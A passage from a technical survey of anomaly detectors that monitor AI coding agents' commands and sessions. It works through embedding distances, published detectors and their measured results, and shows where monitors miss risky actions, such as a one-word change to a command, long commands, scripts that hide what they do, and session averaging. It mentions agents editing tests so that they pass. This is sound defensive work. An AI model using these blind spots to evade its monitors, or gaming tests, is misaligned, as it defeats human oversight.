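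Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which past embeddings vary most. If the rows of the matrix *W* are the leading directions and the embeddings have mean zero, the reconstruction error is

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *W*ᵀ*Wx*‖².

The product *W*ᵀ*Wx* is the part of *x* that lies along those directions, so the error is the squared length of the rest. Normal commands should lie close to a flat surface, but the score doesn't depend on a command's position along that surface. We can compare this score with the Mahalanobis distance on a cloud of past commands centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 along its long axis and 0.03 across it. PCA keeps only the long axis, so its score is the squared distance from that axis.

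| Position of the new command | Mahalanobis distance | PCA reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 from the centre, along the long axis | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 from the centre, across the long axis | 10 | 0.09 |
| 3 from the centre, along the long axis | 10 | 0 |

A detector that used only PCA would miss the command in the last row. That command is ten times as far out as a typical past command, but its reconstruction error is zero because it differs from past commands only in a direction in which they already vary.

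The isolation forest, which the Azure detector *SCADE* applies to daily counts, also works on embeddings. Each of its trees is one series of random splits, and each split cuts the past commands along a single coordinate. The score is

*s*(*x*) = 2^(−*h*(*x*)/*c*(*n*)),

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of splits needed to isolate *x*, and *c*(*n*) is the number one would expect in a random tree with *n* points, about 10.2 for 256 points. A command isolated after four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve splits scores 0.44. There is no need for a mean or a distance, but normal commands should be crowded together along single coordinates. If a command is unusual only in how its coordinates combine, cuts through one coordinate at a time may take long to separate it from the rest.

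A one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, draws a boundary around most of the past commands. In its common form, the score is

*s*(*x*) = *ρ* − ∑ *αᵢ* exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²),

and a positive value means that *x* is outside. Each past command near *x* lowers the score by an amount that depends on its weight *αᵢ*. Training chooses the weights and the offset *ρ* so that no more than a set share of the past commands, often 1% or 5%, falls outside the boundary. With a small *γ*, the normal region is one smooth blob. With a large *γ*, it breaks up into islands around individual commands, and the detector behaves much like a nearest-neighbour search.

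These differences matter most when an agent does several kinds of work. Suppose half of the past commands point at 0 degrees and half at 90. Their average points at 45 degrees, so a new command at 45 degrees has a cosine distance of zero from the average, even though no past command resembles it. Its distance to the nearest past command is 0.29, far above the threshold of 0.05.

### Tests on real command logs

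Liu and Buford applied their detector to 90 days of a company's Unix logs, which covered more than 15,000 users and contained 1.15 million sessions after cleaning. They trained DistilBERT, a small transformer model, from scratch on the commands and computed one embedding per session instead of one per command. They then averaged the anomaly scores from PCA, isolation forest, an autoencoder and COPOD. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs an embedding, much like PCA, but it can also follow curved shapes. COPOD measures how extreme each coordinate is compared with its usual values and combines the results. The security company CrowdStrike had earlier proposed the same scheme.

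The company's data had no labelled attacks, so Liu and Buford could not calculate precision or recall for this detector. They found that sessions generally scored higher if they were long or contained infrequent commands. In one high-scoring session, someone started a temporary web server in a directory of database backups and downloaded data from it. In another, someone wiped disks before installing software. Either could have been routine administration. Liu and Buford report that both their keyword tags and the company's existing scripts had missed some important outliers, but they don't say how many.

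The researchers also trained a classifier to separate abnormal sessions from normal ones, using labels based on a list of suspicious keywords. They labelled a session abnormal if it contained at least three different keywords and normal if it contained none, and left out the 335,322 sessions in between. The classifier's F1 of 0.88 therefore measures how well it reproduced this keyword rule without the borderline cases, not how accurate the anomaly detector is. The list includes `curl`, `chmod` and `kill`, which a coding agent could easily use while installing and restarting a development server.

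Lin and colleagues used a larger dataset, with 30 million training commands and 10 million test commands from about 100,000 machines in a cloud service. The unsupervised PCA score worked well in their example of a command that scanned every port of a network address, a common way to look for services to attack. Its reconstruction error of about 230 put it among the ten highest-scoring of the 10 million test commands. But harmless commands also scored high, such as `mv` with a very long list of complicated file names and `echo` with long meaningless text. To deal with these commands, which they call "abnormal yet benign", Lin and colleagues added labels from a commercial intrusion detection system.

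They used those labels to train a classifier on the embeddings, and set its threshold low enough to catch nearly everything the commercial system had caught. About 83% of the additional alerts were real intrusions, and precision over all alerts was above 99%. The paper gives no comparable precision for the unsupervised score.

Another of their methods, which also used labels, scored a new command by its similarity to the nearest known malicious command, so a higher score was more suspicious. Precision was 57% on the additional alerts and 89% overall. An operator of coding agents could do the same with a collection of recorded attacks, but the detector would then find only commands that resemble those attacks and would no longer be an anomaly detector in the usual sense.

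Lin and colleagues also report an F1 of 99.7% for their classifier and 98.7% for the commercial system. They calculated both scores on the commands that their classifier had flagged, so its recall is 100% by definition. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair.

### Embeddings trained to measure similarity

Predicting hidden tokens teaches a network which words fit together, but doesn't require it to give similar embeddings to commands with the same purpose. Huang and colleagues trained CmdCaliper to do this. They had six language models write 28,520 Windows commands, starting from 2,061 real examples, then asked GPT-4-Turbo to pair each one with another command that served the same purpose, worded differently if possible.

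The training method is called contrastive learning. In a batch of *k* pairs, *xᵢ* is a command, *xᵢ*⁺ is its partner and *E* is the embedding model. Training reduces the loss

−∑ᵢ log [exp(*E*(*xᵢ*) · *E*(*xᵢ*⁺)/*τ*) / ∑ⱼ exp(*E*(*xᵢ*) · *E*(*xⱼ*⁺)/*τ*)],

where *τ* is a positive constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is small when each command is much more similar to its own partner than to the partners of the other commands. For example, take two pairs and a *τ* of 0.1. If a command has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to the other command's partner, its contribution to the loss is about 0.02. If both similarities are 0.9, the contribution is 0.69, and training pushes the unrelated commands apart.

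For the test, Huang and colleagues took 2,807 commands from recorded attacks and again had GPT-4-Turbo write a partner for each. Each method then had to find the partner among 1,000 unrelated commands. It earned 1 point if it ranked the partner first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise. The final score, called the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of these points multiplied by 100. The medium-sized CmdCaliper scored 87.6, compared with 78.2 for the general text model it started from. Levenshtein distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one command into the other, scored 71.2.

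The unrelated commands were the 1,000 least similar ones in the collection. A detector for coding agents faces a harder problem, because a store of past commands contains many that look similar but differ in effect, such as deleting a build directory and deleting a data directory. The paper also claims that the smallest CmdCaliper, with 30 million parameters, beats general models ten times its size. On the measure above, it scored 86.8, which was lower than one of those larger models, at 88.1, but higher than the others.

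In a second test, Huang and colleagues used a public collection of attack commands that covers 55 techniques. They took some commands for each technique as queries and tested whether the model placed the technique's other commands closer to them than commands from different techniques. With a fifth of the commands as queries, CmdCaliper's AUC was 0.87 and the general model's was 0.80. All the commands were attacks, so the test measures how well the embeddings sort attacks by type, not how well they separate attacks from normal work. CmdCaliper also covers only Windows and PowerShell commands, and Huang and colleagues list disguised commands and those nested inside others as unsolved problems. Monitoring an agent that works in a Unix shell would require a different model or at least new tests.

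It isn't clear that better embeddings are worth the added complexity. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) compares models that classify terminal commands, including CmdCaliper, in several attack scenarios. Simple models that look only at the characters or words in a command did as well as the embedding models, and the developers used a simple one for the rest of their work. They suspect that the embedding of a long command loses short patterns that indicate an attack. These classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, so the result might differ for a distance-based detector. Still, it would be sensible to test word-based scores, such as the token rarity in *SCADE*, before using a neural network.

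### Newer systems rely less on distance

Security researchers have since tended to use distance as one part of a larger system. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron (2025), of the security company Sophos, describe two versions of such a system. In one, they embedded a daily sample of 4 million distinct commands and looked for outliers with an isolation forest, PCA and a version of k-means, which measures the distance to the centre of a group. In the other, they ran the system at full scale, on about 50 million commands a day, with hand-designed features instead of embeddings. In both versions they removed near-duplicates by cosine similarity and had OpenAI's o3-mini label the remaining outliers as harmless or malicious.

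The outliers were most useful as examples of unusual but harmless commands. Gelman and Bergeron added them to the training data of an ordinary classifier and tested it on commands from incident investigations. Its AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.89 with outliers from the full-scale version and to 0.81 with outliers from the embedding version. A second classifier, whose original labels came from simple text rules, improved from 0.71 to 0.77 with the full-scale outliers but hardly at all with the embedding outliers. The two versions differed in both features and amount of data, so the results don't show which of these explains the gap. According to Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails*, which announces a follow-up talk for August 2026, the company has extended the method to three types of data and now also collects malicious examples.

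SENTINEL detects malicious Windows commands with four components, including an autoencoder that Shoeb and colleagues trained only on the embeddings of harmless commands. Commands with a reconstruction error above 0.11 go to an analyst. On a test set of 100 commands, half of them from reports on the Volt Typhoon attacks on US infrastructure, the full system classified 92 correctly. But removing the autoencoder changed accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so nearly all of the performance came from components trained on labelled attacks. The dataset was also small, with 7,049 commands, 436 of them malicious.

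In the same test, the BERT language model alone caught only 58% of the malicious commands, although its accuracy on the validation data had been above 99%. That accuracy was misleading because harmless commands outnumbered malicious ones by 15 to 1. SENTINEL caught 94% of the malicious commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, a high rate for an agent that runs dozens of commands per session.

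Another way to avoid distances is to use a language model's own predictions. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes CAPTAIN, a detector that scores log entries by their perplexity. For an entry with *n* tokens, perplexity is usually

exp(−(1/*n*) ∑ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th token in its context. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 1/50, it is 50. The developers trained CAPTAIN only on harmless logs, so an entry that would be surprising in normal operation should get a high score. There is no need to store past commands or choose a shape for normal behaviour. However, a new file name or commit message can also be surprising, so the basic weakness of anomaly scores remains.

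### A gate for agent actions

Superlinked, which sells software for running embedding models, has published a small open-source system that applies the method to AI agents. Superlinked's *A hijacked AI agent still has valid credentials. Check its behavior instead* describes the system as a gate between an agent and the services it uses. The agent's software sends each proposed action to the gate, which compares it with a record of what that agent normally does. In the main example, an agent that normally reads logs and restarts programs asks to open a firewall to the whole internet. Its credentials are valid, so an ordinary permission check would let the request through.

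The gate uses three models. The first computes an embedding of the action, so that restarting a different program still looks like a restart. The second scores how well the action fits the agent's usual pattern, and the third searches the text for sensitive terms such as credentials, network ranges and words for destructive operations. The gate then allows or blocks the action. In watch mode, the default, it only reports what it would have blocked, like Prempti in log-only mode. In a test with five simultaneous requests, half of the decisions took less than 295 milliseconds, though after a cold start some took about ten seconds.

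Superlinked reports that the gate caught 100% of the attacks with no false positives. The test used 3 attacks and 15 harmless actions, all supplied by the vendor. The same 15 actions made up the baseline, so a nearest-neighbour detector would give each of them a distance of zero, whatever the quality of its embeddings. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the gate would flag new harmless actions.

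Three attacks are also too few to estimate recall. A detector that catches half of all attacks would still catch all three in one test out of eight. Because the third model looks for sensitive terms, it might have caught the attacks without any comparison with past behaviour. The project shows that an operator can put such a gate in front of an agent with a tolerable delay, but it doesn't show that the gate can distinguish harmful actions from unusual but harmless ones.

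### Applying the scores to a model's activations

Detectors can also apply these formulas to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers and tested whether harder questions that triggered the faulty rule scored higher. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's results were good on arithmetic but near chance on judging sentiment and city populations, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. Naagarajan and Streif used a simpler version of the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations, to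 find customer-service agents that had failed without an error message. This version had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for text embeddings, although embeddings reached 0.81 in a related test where GPT-4o played the customer. Most of these failures were unfinished tasks, so the results don't show whether activations reveal harmful actions. Few operators could use such a detector anyway, because it needs access to the model's internals. A company that runs Claude Code or Codex CLI with the provider's hosted models receives their text and tool requests but not their activations. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes the same limit for a detector that reads a model's attention weights.

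## Why embeddings misjudge security-relevant commands

A detector that measures distances between embeddings depends on what its embedding model treats as similar. Most models learn similarity from words that occur together, while CmdCaliper learned it from pairs of commands with the same purpose. Both kinds of training place commands with similar topics or forms close together, but whether a command is dangerous often depends on a detail, such as one path, option or host name.

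The detector from the two-dimensional example has past commands at 0, 10 and 20 degrees and a threshold of 0.05. Suppose the command at 20 degrees is `git push staging main`, which the web shop's agents use to upload new code to a test server. An agent then runs `git push production main`, which in this project puts the unfinished code on the live site. Only the target differs, so the new command lies at 22 degrees. Its distance from the nearest past command is 0.0006, and the detector raises no alert. Another agent runs the usual tests with `make check` instead of `pytest`. If that command lies at 45 degrees, its distance is 0.094 and the detector flags it.

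Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. The harmless test run at 13 degrees had a distance of 0.0014, more than twice that of the push to the live site, so any threshold low enough to catch the push would also flag the test run. The angles are invented, but real embeddings can fail in the same way for several reasons.

### One decisive word

The command `git clean -n` lists the files that Git would delete, and `git clean -f` deletes them. A rough calculation shows why such a small change hardly moves an embedding. Suppose the embedding is the average of *n* token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other except for the old and new versions of the changed token, which have a cosine similarity of *r*. The distance between the two commands is then

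*d* = (1 − *r*)/*n*.

The words "staging" and "production" appear in similar commands, so *r* will be high. With *r* = 0.9 and four tokens, the distance is 0.025, half the threshold. In a real network, the changed word also affects the vectors of its neighbours, so the formula is only approximate.

CmdCaliper's training does little to push such commands apart, because the other commands in a training batch are mostly unrelated and the model rarely has to separate two deletions with different targets. Huang and colleagues also accepted training commands with minor syntax errors, because a mistyped command still has a recognisable purpose. Accepting them is reasonable for finding variants of a known attack, but an agent that mistypes a path may delete the wrong directory.

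Most direct measurements of this weakness use ordinary sentences, in which a single "not" reverses the meaning. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a widely used type of embedding model scored a sentence's similarity to its paraphrase at 0.89 and to its negation at 0.95. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 44-word sentence, one with the extra words "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them.

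*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) warns against concluding that embeddings can't represent negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words, so a test that compares reversals with restatements largely measures word overlap. The paper calculates overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. It was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. On one small test set, cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.27, worse than guessing. A fair test would also need reversals with few shared words and restatements with many.

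The comparison is unfair but realistic for someone running a detector. The push to the live site shares nearly all its words with a routine command, while `make check` shares none with `pytest`.

Embeddings of two commands may be close together and still contain the information needed to tell the commands apart. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match pictures with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For two vectors of equal length, that is a cosine distance of 0.31²/2, or about 0.048. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn to weight this direction heavily, but cosine distance gives it no extra weight, so embeddings that work well in a classifier can still work badly in an anomaly detector that uses cosine distance.

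### Long commands

The number of tokens is in the denominator of the formula, so the same change produces a smaller distance in a longer command. Suppose an agent starts the web shop's tests with a 40-token command that sets many options, including the database. If the agent names the live database instead of the test one, only one token changes. Even if the two names are unrelated, with *r* = 0, the distance is 1/40, or 0.025.

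Length can also hide what two commands have in common. With the same simplified vectors, a command of 8 tokens and one of 40 that share a decisive 6-token pattern have a similarity of only 6/√(8 × 40), or about 0.34. A search for the pattern itself would match both commands.

Averaging token vectors causes part of the problem. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared several ways of combining token vectors into one embedding, including averaging them and taking only the last one, which in these models can draw on all the text before it. On a dataset of spam text messages, taking the last vector gave a higher AUC than averaging for all nine versions of Llama and Mistral tested. For one version of Llama 3, the AUC was 0.91 with the last vector and 0.72 with averaging. This shows that averaging can weaken a signal, but because text messages are short, it doesn't show how the effect grows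 with length.

An operator could also cut a long command into pieces, score each one, and use the highest score. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* suggests splitting text this way as future work. However, more pieces mean a higher chance of a false alarm. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a command made of ten independent harmless pieces has a nearly 10% chance of causing a false alarm.

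### Text that doesn't show the effect

Suppose the web shop's agents run `python report.py` every morning to print the previous day's sales. An agent then edits the script so that it also corrects prices in the database. The next morning's command has the same text, so its distance from the baseline is zero. A better embedding model can't change that, because the edit is in the file. The same is true of `make`, `npm test` and any other command that takes its instructions from a file, and coding agents write and run such files all the time.

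People have trouble with these commands too. In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise misuse of five legitimate Windows programs. Its F1 score was lowest, at 0.88, for MSBuild, which builds software according to a project file. Even security experts sometimes couldn't tell from an MSBuild command whether it was malicious. The dataset contained only 33 malicious MSBuild commands, which may also have lowered the score.

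If the detector stored a fingerprint of each script and reported any change, most of its alerts would be about normal work, because coding agents routinely edit scripts.

### Harmless novelty

The first three weaknesses lead to missed cases, while random names cause false alarms. An agent that reads `/tmp/tmp.k3J9xQ/output.log` is probably checking the output of a program it has just run, and the operating system generated the directory name. If the tokenizer splits that name into eight fragments that match nothing in past commands, and the command has four other, familiar tokens, its distance from an otherwise identical command is 8/12, or 0.67. The push to the live site scored 0.025 by the same simplified calculation.

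Command logs contain many rare words. The logs that Ongun and colleagues used to train their embeddings contained 358 million words, 2 million of them distinct. The researchers replaced words that occurred fewer than five times with a single "rare" marker, which left about 271,000 distinct words. They also replaced numbers with a separate marker.

Masking makes random file names look the same, which reduces false alarms, but masking network addresses can hide an unfamiliar server. The researchers partly made up for this by counting the rare words in each command, because malicious commands often contained many of them. That count would be a poor warning sign for a coding agent, whose commit messages and test names often contain new words.

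### Word counts against embeddings

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Google, December 2025) is the most relevant comparison on real commands. The paper tests detection of three types of attack: commands that give someone remote control of a machine, the use of known hacking tools, and the misuse of legitimate system programs. In Google's system, deliberately broad rules first select possible attacks, and a classifier then removes most of the false alarms.

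For each type, a language model wrote 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative training examples. The test commands came from a year of Google's security investigations and included confirmed incidents and harmless commands that closely resembled attacks. The researchers checked all the labels afterwards.

The researchers compared three ways of turning a command into numbers for the classifier. The lexical model replaced numbers and network addresses with placeholders, then counted n-grams (short sequences of words). The other two methods used the embedding models CmdCaliper and RETSim. RETSim is designed for finding near-duplicate texts. The researchers call lexical models "more effective", but the one they tested only matched the embedding models, so the safer conclusion is that the embeddings brought no gain.

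To show how embeddings blur long commands, the researchers give two examples that contain the same telltale pattern, which makes up most of one but only a small part of the other. The lexical model put both in the same class, while most of the embedding models they tried did not. The researchers also suggest that the embedding models needed more training data. More data could remove that problem but might not stop the blurring, and the researchers didn't separate the two explanations.

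The choice of comparison models may also have favoured the lexical model. CmdCaliper was trained on Windows commands, whereas most of the paper's examples of remote-control attacks are Unix commands. RETSim is designed to recognise near-copies, so it should be fairly insensitive to small edits.

In further tests on remote-control commands, the lexical model's best F1 was 0.83 with 100 synthetic training examples, 0.93 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 20,000. With a set of 70 attacks and 3,500 harmless commands that an expert collected by hand over several days, it was 0.88. Each score is the highest at any threshold, so a threshold chosen in advance could do worse. In daily use, the rules reduced about 250 billion logged events to 70,000, the classifier reduced those to 5, and staff received about one ticket every two days.

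These results all come from supervised detection. Without labelled attacks, an anomaly detector that looked for rare n-grams would flag the random directory name as readily as the push to the live site, so the study doesn't show that word counts make a good anomaly detector. But its finding that a short pattern obvious in word counts can be hard to recover from an embedding also applies to anomaly detection.

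A smaller test had slightly different results. On the 100 commands that Shoeb and colleagues used to test SENTINEL, the BERT language model classified only four more correctly than a model based on weighted word counts (74 versus 70). A network that processes individual characters classified 78 correctly.

### Does the embedding or the detector matter more?

Two recent benchmarks compare embeddings and anomaly detectors on ordinary text. Both take existing collections of labelled texts and treat one or more categories as normal and others as anomalies. The detectors learn only from normal texts.

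A poor choice of embeddings or detector can make anomaly detection much less accurate. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 methods on eight datasets. The detector LUNAR, which applies a neural network to a text's nearest neighbours, had an AUC of 0.65 on restaurant and shop reviews with BERT embeddings and 0.95 with OpenAI embeddings. On news articles, the AUC with OpenAI embeddings ranged from 0.47 to 0.92 depending on the detector.

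Xiao and Fan tested 33 embeddings on 12 datasets. The table gives the average AUC of five detectors with GloVe (an older set of word vectors), across all embeddings, and with the best embedding for each dataset.

| Detector | GloVe | Average embedding | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One-class SVM | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Autoencoder | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
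| PCA | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Isolation forest | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Replacing GloVe with the best embedding raises the AUC by 0.16 to 0.23, while the detectors in the last column differ by only 0.10. In that column, the embedding therefore matters more than the detector, and the neural detectors did no better than simpler ones. But the embeddings there are the best of 33 for each dataset, picked using the test results, a choice that an operator with no labelled anomalies can't make. In the middle column, the choice of detector matters about as much as replacing GloVe.

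General rankings are of limited help in choosing an embedding model. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested models on small, controlled changes to sentences and found that their scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with their scores on MTEB, a broad benchmark. One model that led its size class on MTEB came 20th on the *Sentence Smith* test.

For commands, the type of anomaly matters more than either average. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan tested two detectors on embeddings based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When the anomalies were encyclopedia entries on a different subject, AUC was often above 0.95. On two sets of film reviews, where positive reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalies, AUC was between 0.48 and 0.56, close to guessing. Positive and negative reviews share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and so do the commands for the pushes to the test server and the live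 site.

The researchers also gave 100 normal texts to a chat version of Mistral 7B and asked it to score new ones. Its AUC on the two sets of reviews was 0.73 and 0.82, so a small language model could detect a difference that embedding distances did not capture. But its average over all datasets was only 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the embedding methods. Both language models in the experiment are small and old, so these averages are weak evidence of how a current LLM reviewer would perform.

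Looking at tokens can help detect spam messages, but its advantage over embeddings isn't reliable even on this one kind of text. In NLP-ADBench, a method called DATE, which looks for out-of-place tokens, had an AUC of 0.94 on spam, while LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings had 0.72. Li and colleagues explain that spam often contains distinctive tokens, such as phone numbers and urgent phrases. But Xiao and Fan measured only 0.73 for DATE on their version of the data, and 0.95 for nearest neighbours with the best embedding.

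### Training the model on harder examples

Many proposals for improving the embeddings add domain-specific training data. CmdCaliper shows that this helps a model recognise commands with the same purpose. To separate the two pushes, the model would also need examples of commands that look alike but have different consequences.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes this kind of training for sentences. A language model generates groups of three texts, and contrastive training is meant to move the embedding of the first closer to the second and away from the third. For commands, the first text could be `git push staging main`, the second a differently worded command with the same effect, and the third `git push production main`.

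Extra training may not correct an embedding model's errors. Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings cites earlier experiments in which BERT and two related models still had trouble with negation after extra training on it. Commands add another difficulty because the important differences often depend on facts about one company. If a company calls its live server "blue" and its test server "green", no general training set can teach a model which one needs care.

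### Comparing the parts of a command

A parser can split a command into its program, options and targets, and the detector can compare each part with its own history. Suppose the web shop's agents have pushed code 212 times, always to the test server. A simple score for the destination is −ln *p*, where

*p* = (*c* + 1)/(*N* + 2),

Here, *c* is the number of earlier pushes to that destination and *N* is the total number of earlier pushes. The added constants keep the probability of a new destination above zero. A push to the test server scores −ln(213/214), or 0.005, and the first push to the live site scores −ln(1/214), or 5.4. The length of the rest of the command does not affect the score. The operator can also configure the detector to ignore names in the temporary directory while still checking host names.

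Parsing can therefore reduce three of the weaknesses, but it can't show what `python report.py` does. It also takes work, since each program has its own grammar. In `git clean`, the option `-n` prevents deletion, while in `head` it sets the number of lines to print. A command may also contain nested commands or variables whose values parsing can't determine. Some parts, such as the names of edited files, are new so often that their novelty is weak evidence of an anomaly.

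*StateMirror* (2026) shows that structured checks are practical for coding agents. It derives conditions from a proposed tool call and tests them on the machine before the call runs. For example, a call to edit a file could require that the file exists. The checks had a precision of 0.94 and delays measured in milliseconds, and their feedback corrected 95% of the invalid calls. But StateMirror looks for calls that rest on false assumptions, so the push to the live site would pass because the server and the code both exist.

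### Combining words and embeddings

An operator can use words and embeddings together. Ongun and colleagues scored each word by how often it appeared in malicious commands of the same program. A classifier that used only these scores had an accuracy of 0.94, and one that used only embeddings had 0.92. Combining the two brought no improvement until the researchers also used the scores as weights when averaging the word vectors, so that suspicious words counted for more. Accuracy then rose to 0.96. This weighting counteracts blurring, but on a dataset of 1,987 commands, a gain of two percentage points is only about 40 commands.

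The scores also depend on labelled attacks. Some of the highest scores went to the names of attack-simulation tools, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise security tests. Without labels, the detector could weight words by their rarity, as the Azure detector SCADE does, but then random file names would dominate the average.

SENTINEL combines a language model with a character-level network. When Shoeb and colleagues removed the character-level network, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, the largest loss from removing any one component. This supports combining the two kinds of features, but SENTINEL was trained on labelled attacks.

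### Scoring files and connections

The detector can also score what an action touches instead of how the command is worded. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns rules from coding-agent sessions that went wrong. For each step, it records the tool's name and arguments, the file paths, the exit status and any repository changes. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses tool inputs and outputs, which an operator can collect at a gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

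Operating system records can also show what a script did. If `python report.py` writes to a file it has never written to before, a baseline of file writes can flag the change even though the command is the same. The push to the live site would appear as a connection to a new server. These records don't depend on how the agent worded the command, so they also avoid blurring.

The main drawback is that a command's effects appear only once it has started, whereas the proposed command can be checked before it runs, so the operator may learn of a deletion after the files are gone. Running the command first in an isolated copy of the system would help, though the copy may not include the live database or the real server. Harmless actions can also still look unusual, because installing one software package can create thousands of new files. Some effects are ambiguous too. If the sales report already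 reads from the live database, the connection record looks the same when the edited script starts changing prices, and the operator would need the database's query log to tell the difference.

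## Scoring whole sessions instead of single commands

An action can look routine on its own and still be wrong because of what the agent did before it. Suppose the web shop's developers now let their agents publish code. The agents normally run the tests, push the code to the test server and then push it to the live site. One day an agent pushes to the live site before running the tests. All of its commands are in the baseline, so each has a distance of zero, but customers are using untested code.

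The task can matter as much as the order of the actions. Suppose an agent runs the export test, which fails, then changes the result that the test expects, reruns the test and commits. These same actions complete the task if the developer asked for tests that match a new export format, but hide the bug if the developer asked for a working export function.

### How regular the order is

A detector can use the order of actions only if normal sessions have some order. *EPISTEME* (2026) had coding agents declare the purpose of each tool call and found that a test or other check directly followed 73% of the calls that changed something. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), agents ran a check at some point after their final edit in about 89% of the collected sessions with edits. A missing check is therefore some evidence of a problem. But a detector that required a check immediately after every change would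 flag more than a quarter of the changes in *EPISTEME*.

*Taxi* (2026) measured how predictable the next step is in agents that read flagged code and give a verdict on it. With 29 categories of behaviour, the uncertainty about the next step was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to a choice among 18 equally likely behaviours. Knowing the current step reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 behaviours. Also knowing the step before that removed at most another 0.02 bits. A table of neighbouring pairs, simpler than the one Forrest and colleagues built from system calls, would therefore capture most of the short-range order in these sessions, but most of the uncertainty about the next step would remain.

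Agents also vary when the task stays the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on 500 tasks. Repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), an agent correctly answered the same question about code twice, using different steps each time. A detector that accepted only one sequence of steps for each task would raise many false alarms.

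### What averaging does to one bad step

The simplest way to score a session is to average the embeddings of its steps and measure how far the average lies from normal. Suppose a session has 20 steps with embeddings of length 1. Nineteen are identical and normal, and one, the upload of the customer table, is at right angles to them. The average has the coordinates 19/20 and 1/20, so its cosine distance from the normal direction is

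1 − 19/√(19² + 1²) ≈ 0.0014.

The upload alone has a distance of 1, over 700 times the session's distance. The session is as close to normal as the harmless test run with a new file name in the earlier two-dimensional example. With a threshold of 0.05, one step in the abnormal direction would raise an alert only in a session of four steps or fewer. In a 20-step session, an alert would require five such steps.

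Lowering the threshold enough to catch the upload would also flag harmless sessions, because their mix of steps varies. Suppose the vectors for reads and test runs are at right angles and a typical session has ten of each. A session with 12 reads and 8 test runs is then 0.019 from the typical one, about 14 times the distance caused by the upload.

The detector can score each step separately and then combine the scores. If 19 steps score 0 and the upload scores 1, the average is 0.05, which loses less information than averaging the embeddings. Taking the highest score keeps the upload's full score of 1. But false alarms then add up over the steps, as they do over the pieces of a long command. If each harmless step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 33% of harmless 40-step sessions will raise an alert. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that only one harmless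 step in 4,000 exceeds.

Naagarajan and Streif compared these ways of combining scores for their activation-based detector, which they tested on customer-service and maths agents. Using the highest score was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets. It worked well where agents gave up on a task, because one step stood out. On one such dataset, the AUC was 0.81 with the highest score and 0.65 with the average. When agents got maths problems wrong, several steps differed slightly, so averaging the three highest scores often worked better.

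None of these combinations would catch the agent that published code before testing it, because they all ignore the order of steps and no single step was unusual.

### Comparing a session with its task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) started with averaged embeddings and ended with a neural network that reads the steps in order. The normal sessions came from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. Galileo's sessions are lists of plain-language steps in fields such as banking and telecoms, and AgentAlign's are structured tool calls. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal sessions. In one example, an agent that should be changing a customer's phone services also searches for new applications to download.

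Advani first hypothesized that a bad session would be an outlier among averaged embeddings. Three standard detectors used to test this had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69. The test set contained 836 anomalous and 1,000 normal sessions, so flagging every session would have scored 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors. Advani attributes the poor results to averaging, which is consistent with the calculation above. But averaging may not be the whole explanation, since a search for new applications could look normal even if the detector scored it separately.

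The next hypothesis was that a bad session doesn't match its task. Advani trained a small embedding model to place each task close to its own session and far from other sessions. F1 rose to about 0.82, but the model performed poorly when the session format changed and still didn't account for the order of steps.

The final version, Trajectory Guard, combines the comparison with the task and a model of the sequence. One network turns the task into a vector *t* of 128 numbers. Another, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), reads the step embeddings one after another and updates a memory of fixed size, which becomes the session vector *s*. A decoder then tries to reconstruct all the steps from *s*. With the usual form of the triplet loss that Advani used, training reduces

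max(0, *d*(*t*, *s*) − *d*(*t*, *s*′) + 1) + 0.5*R*,
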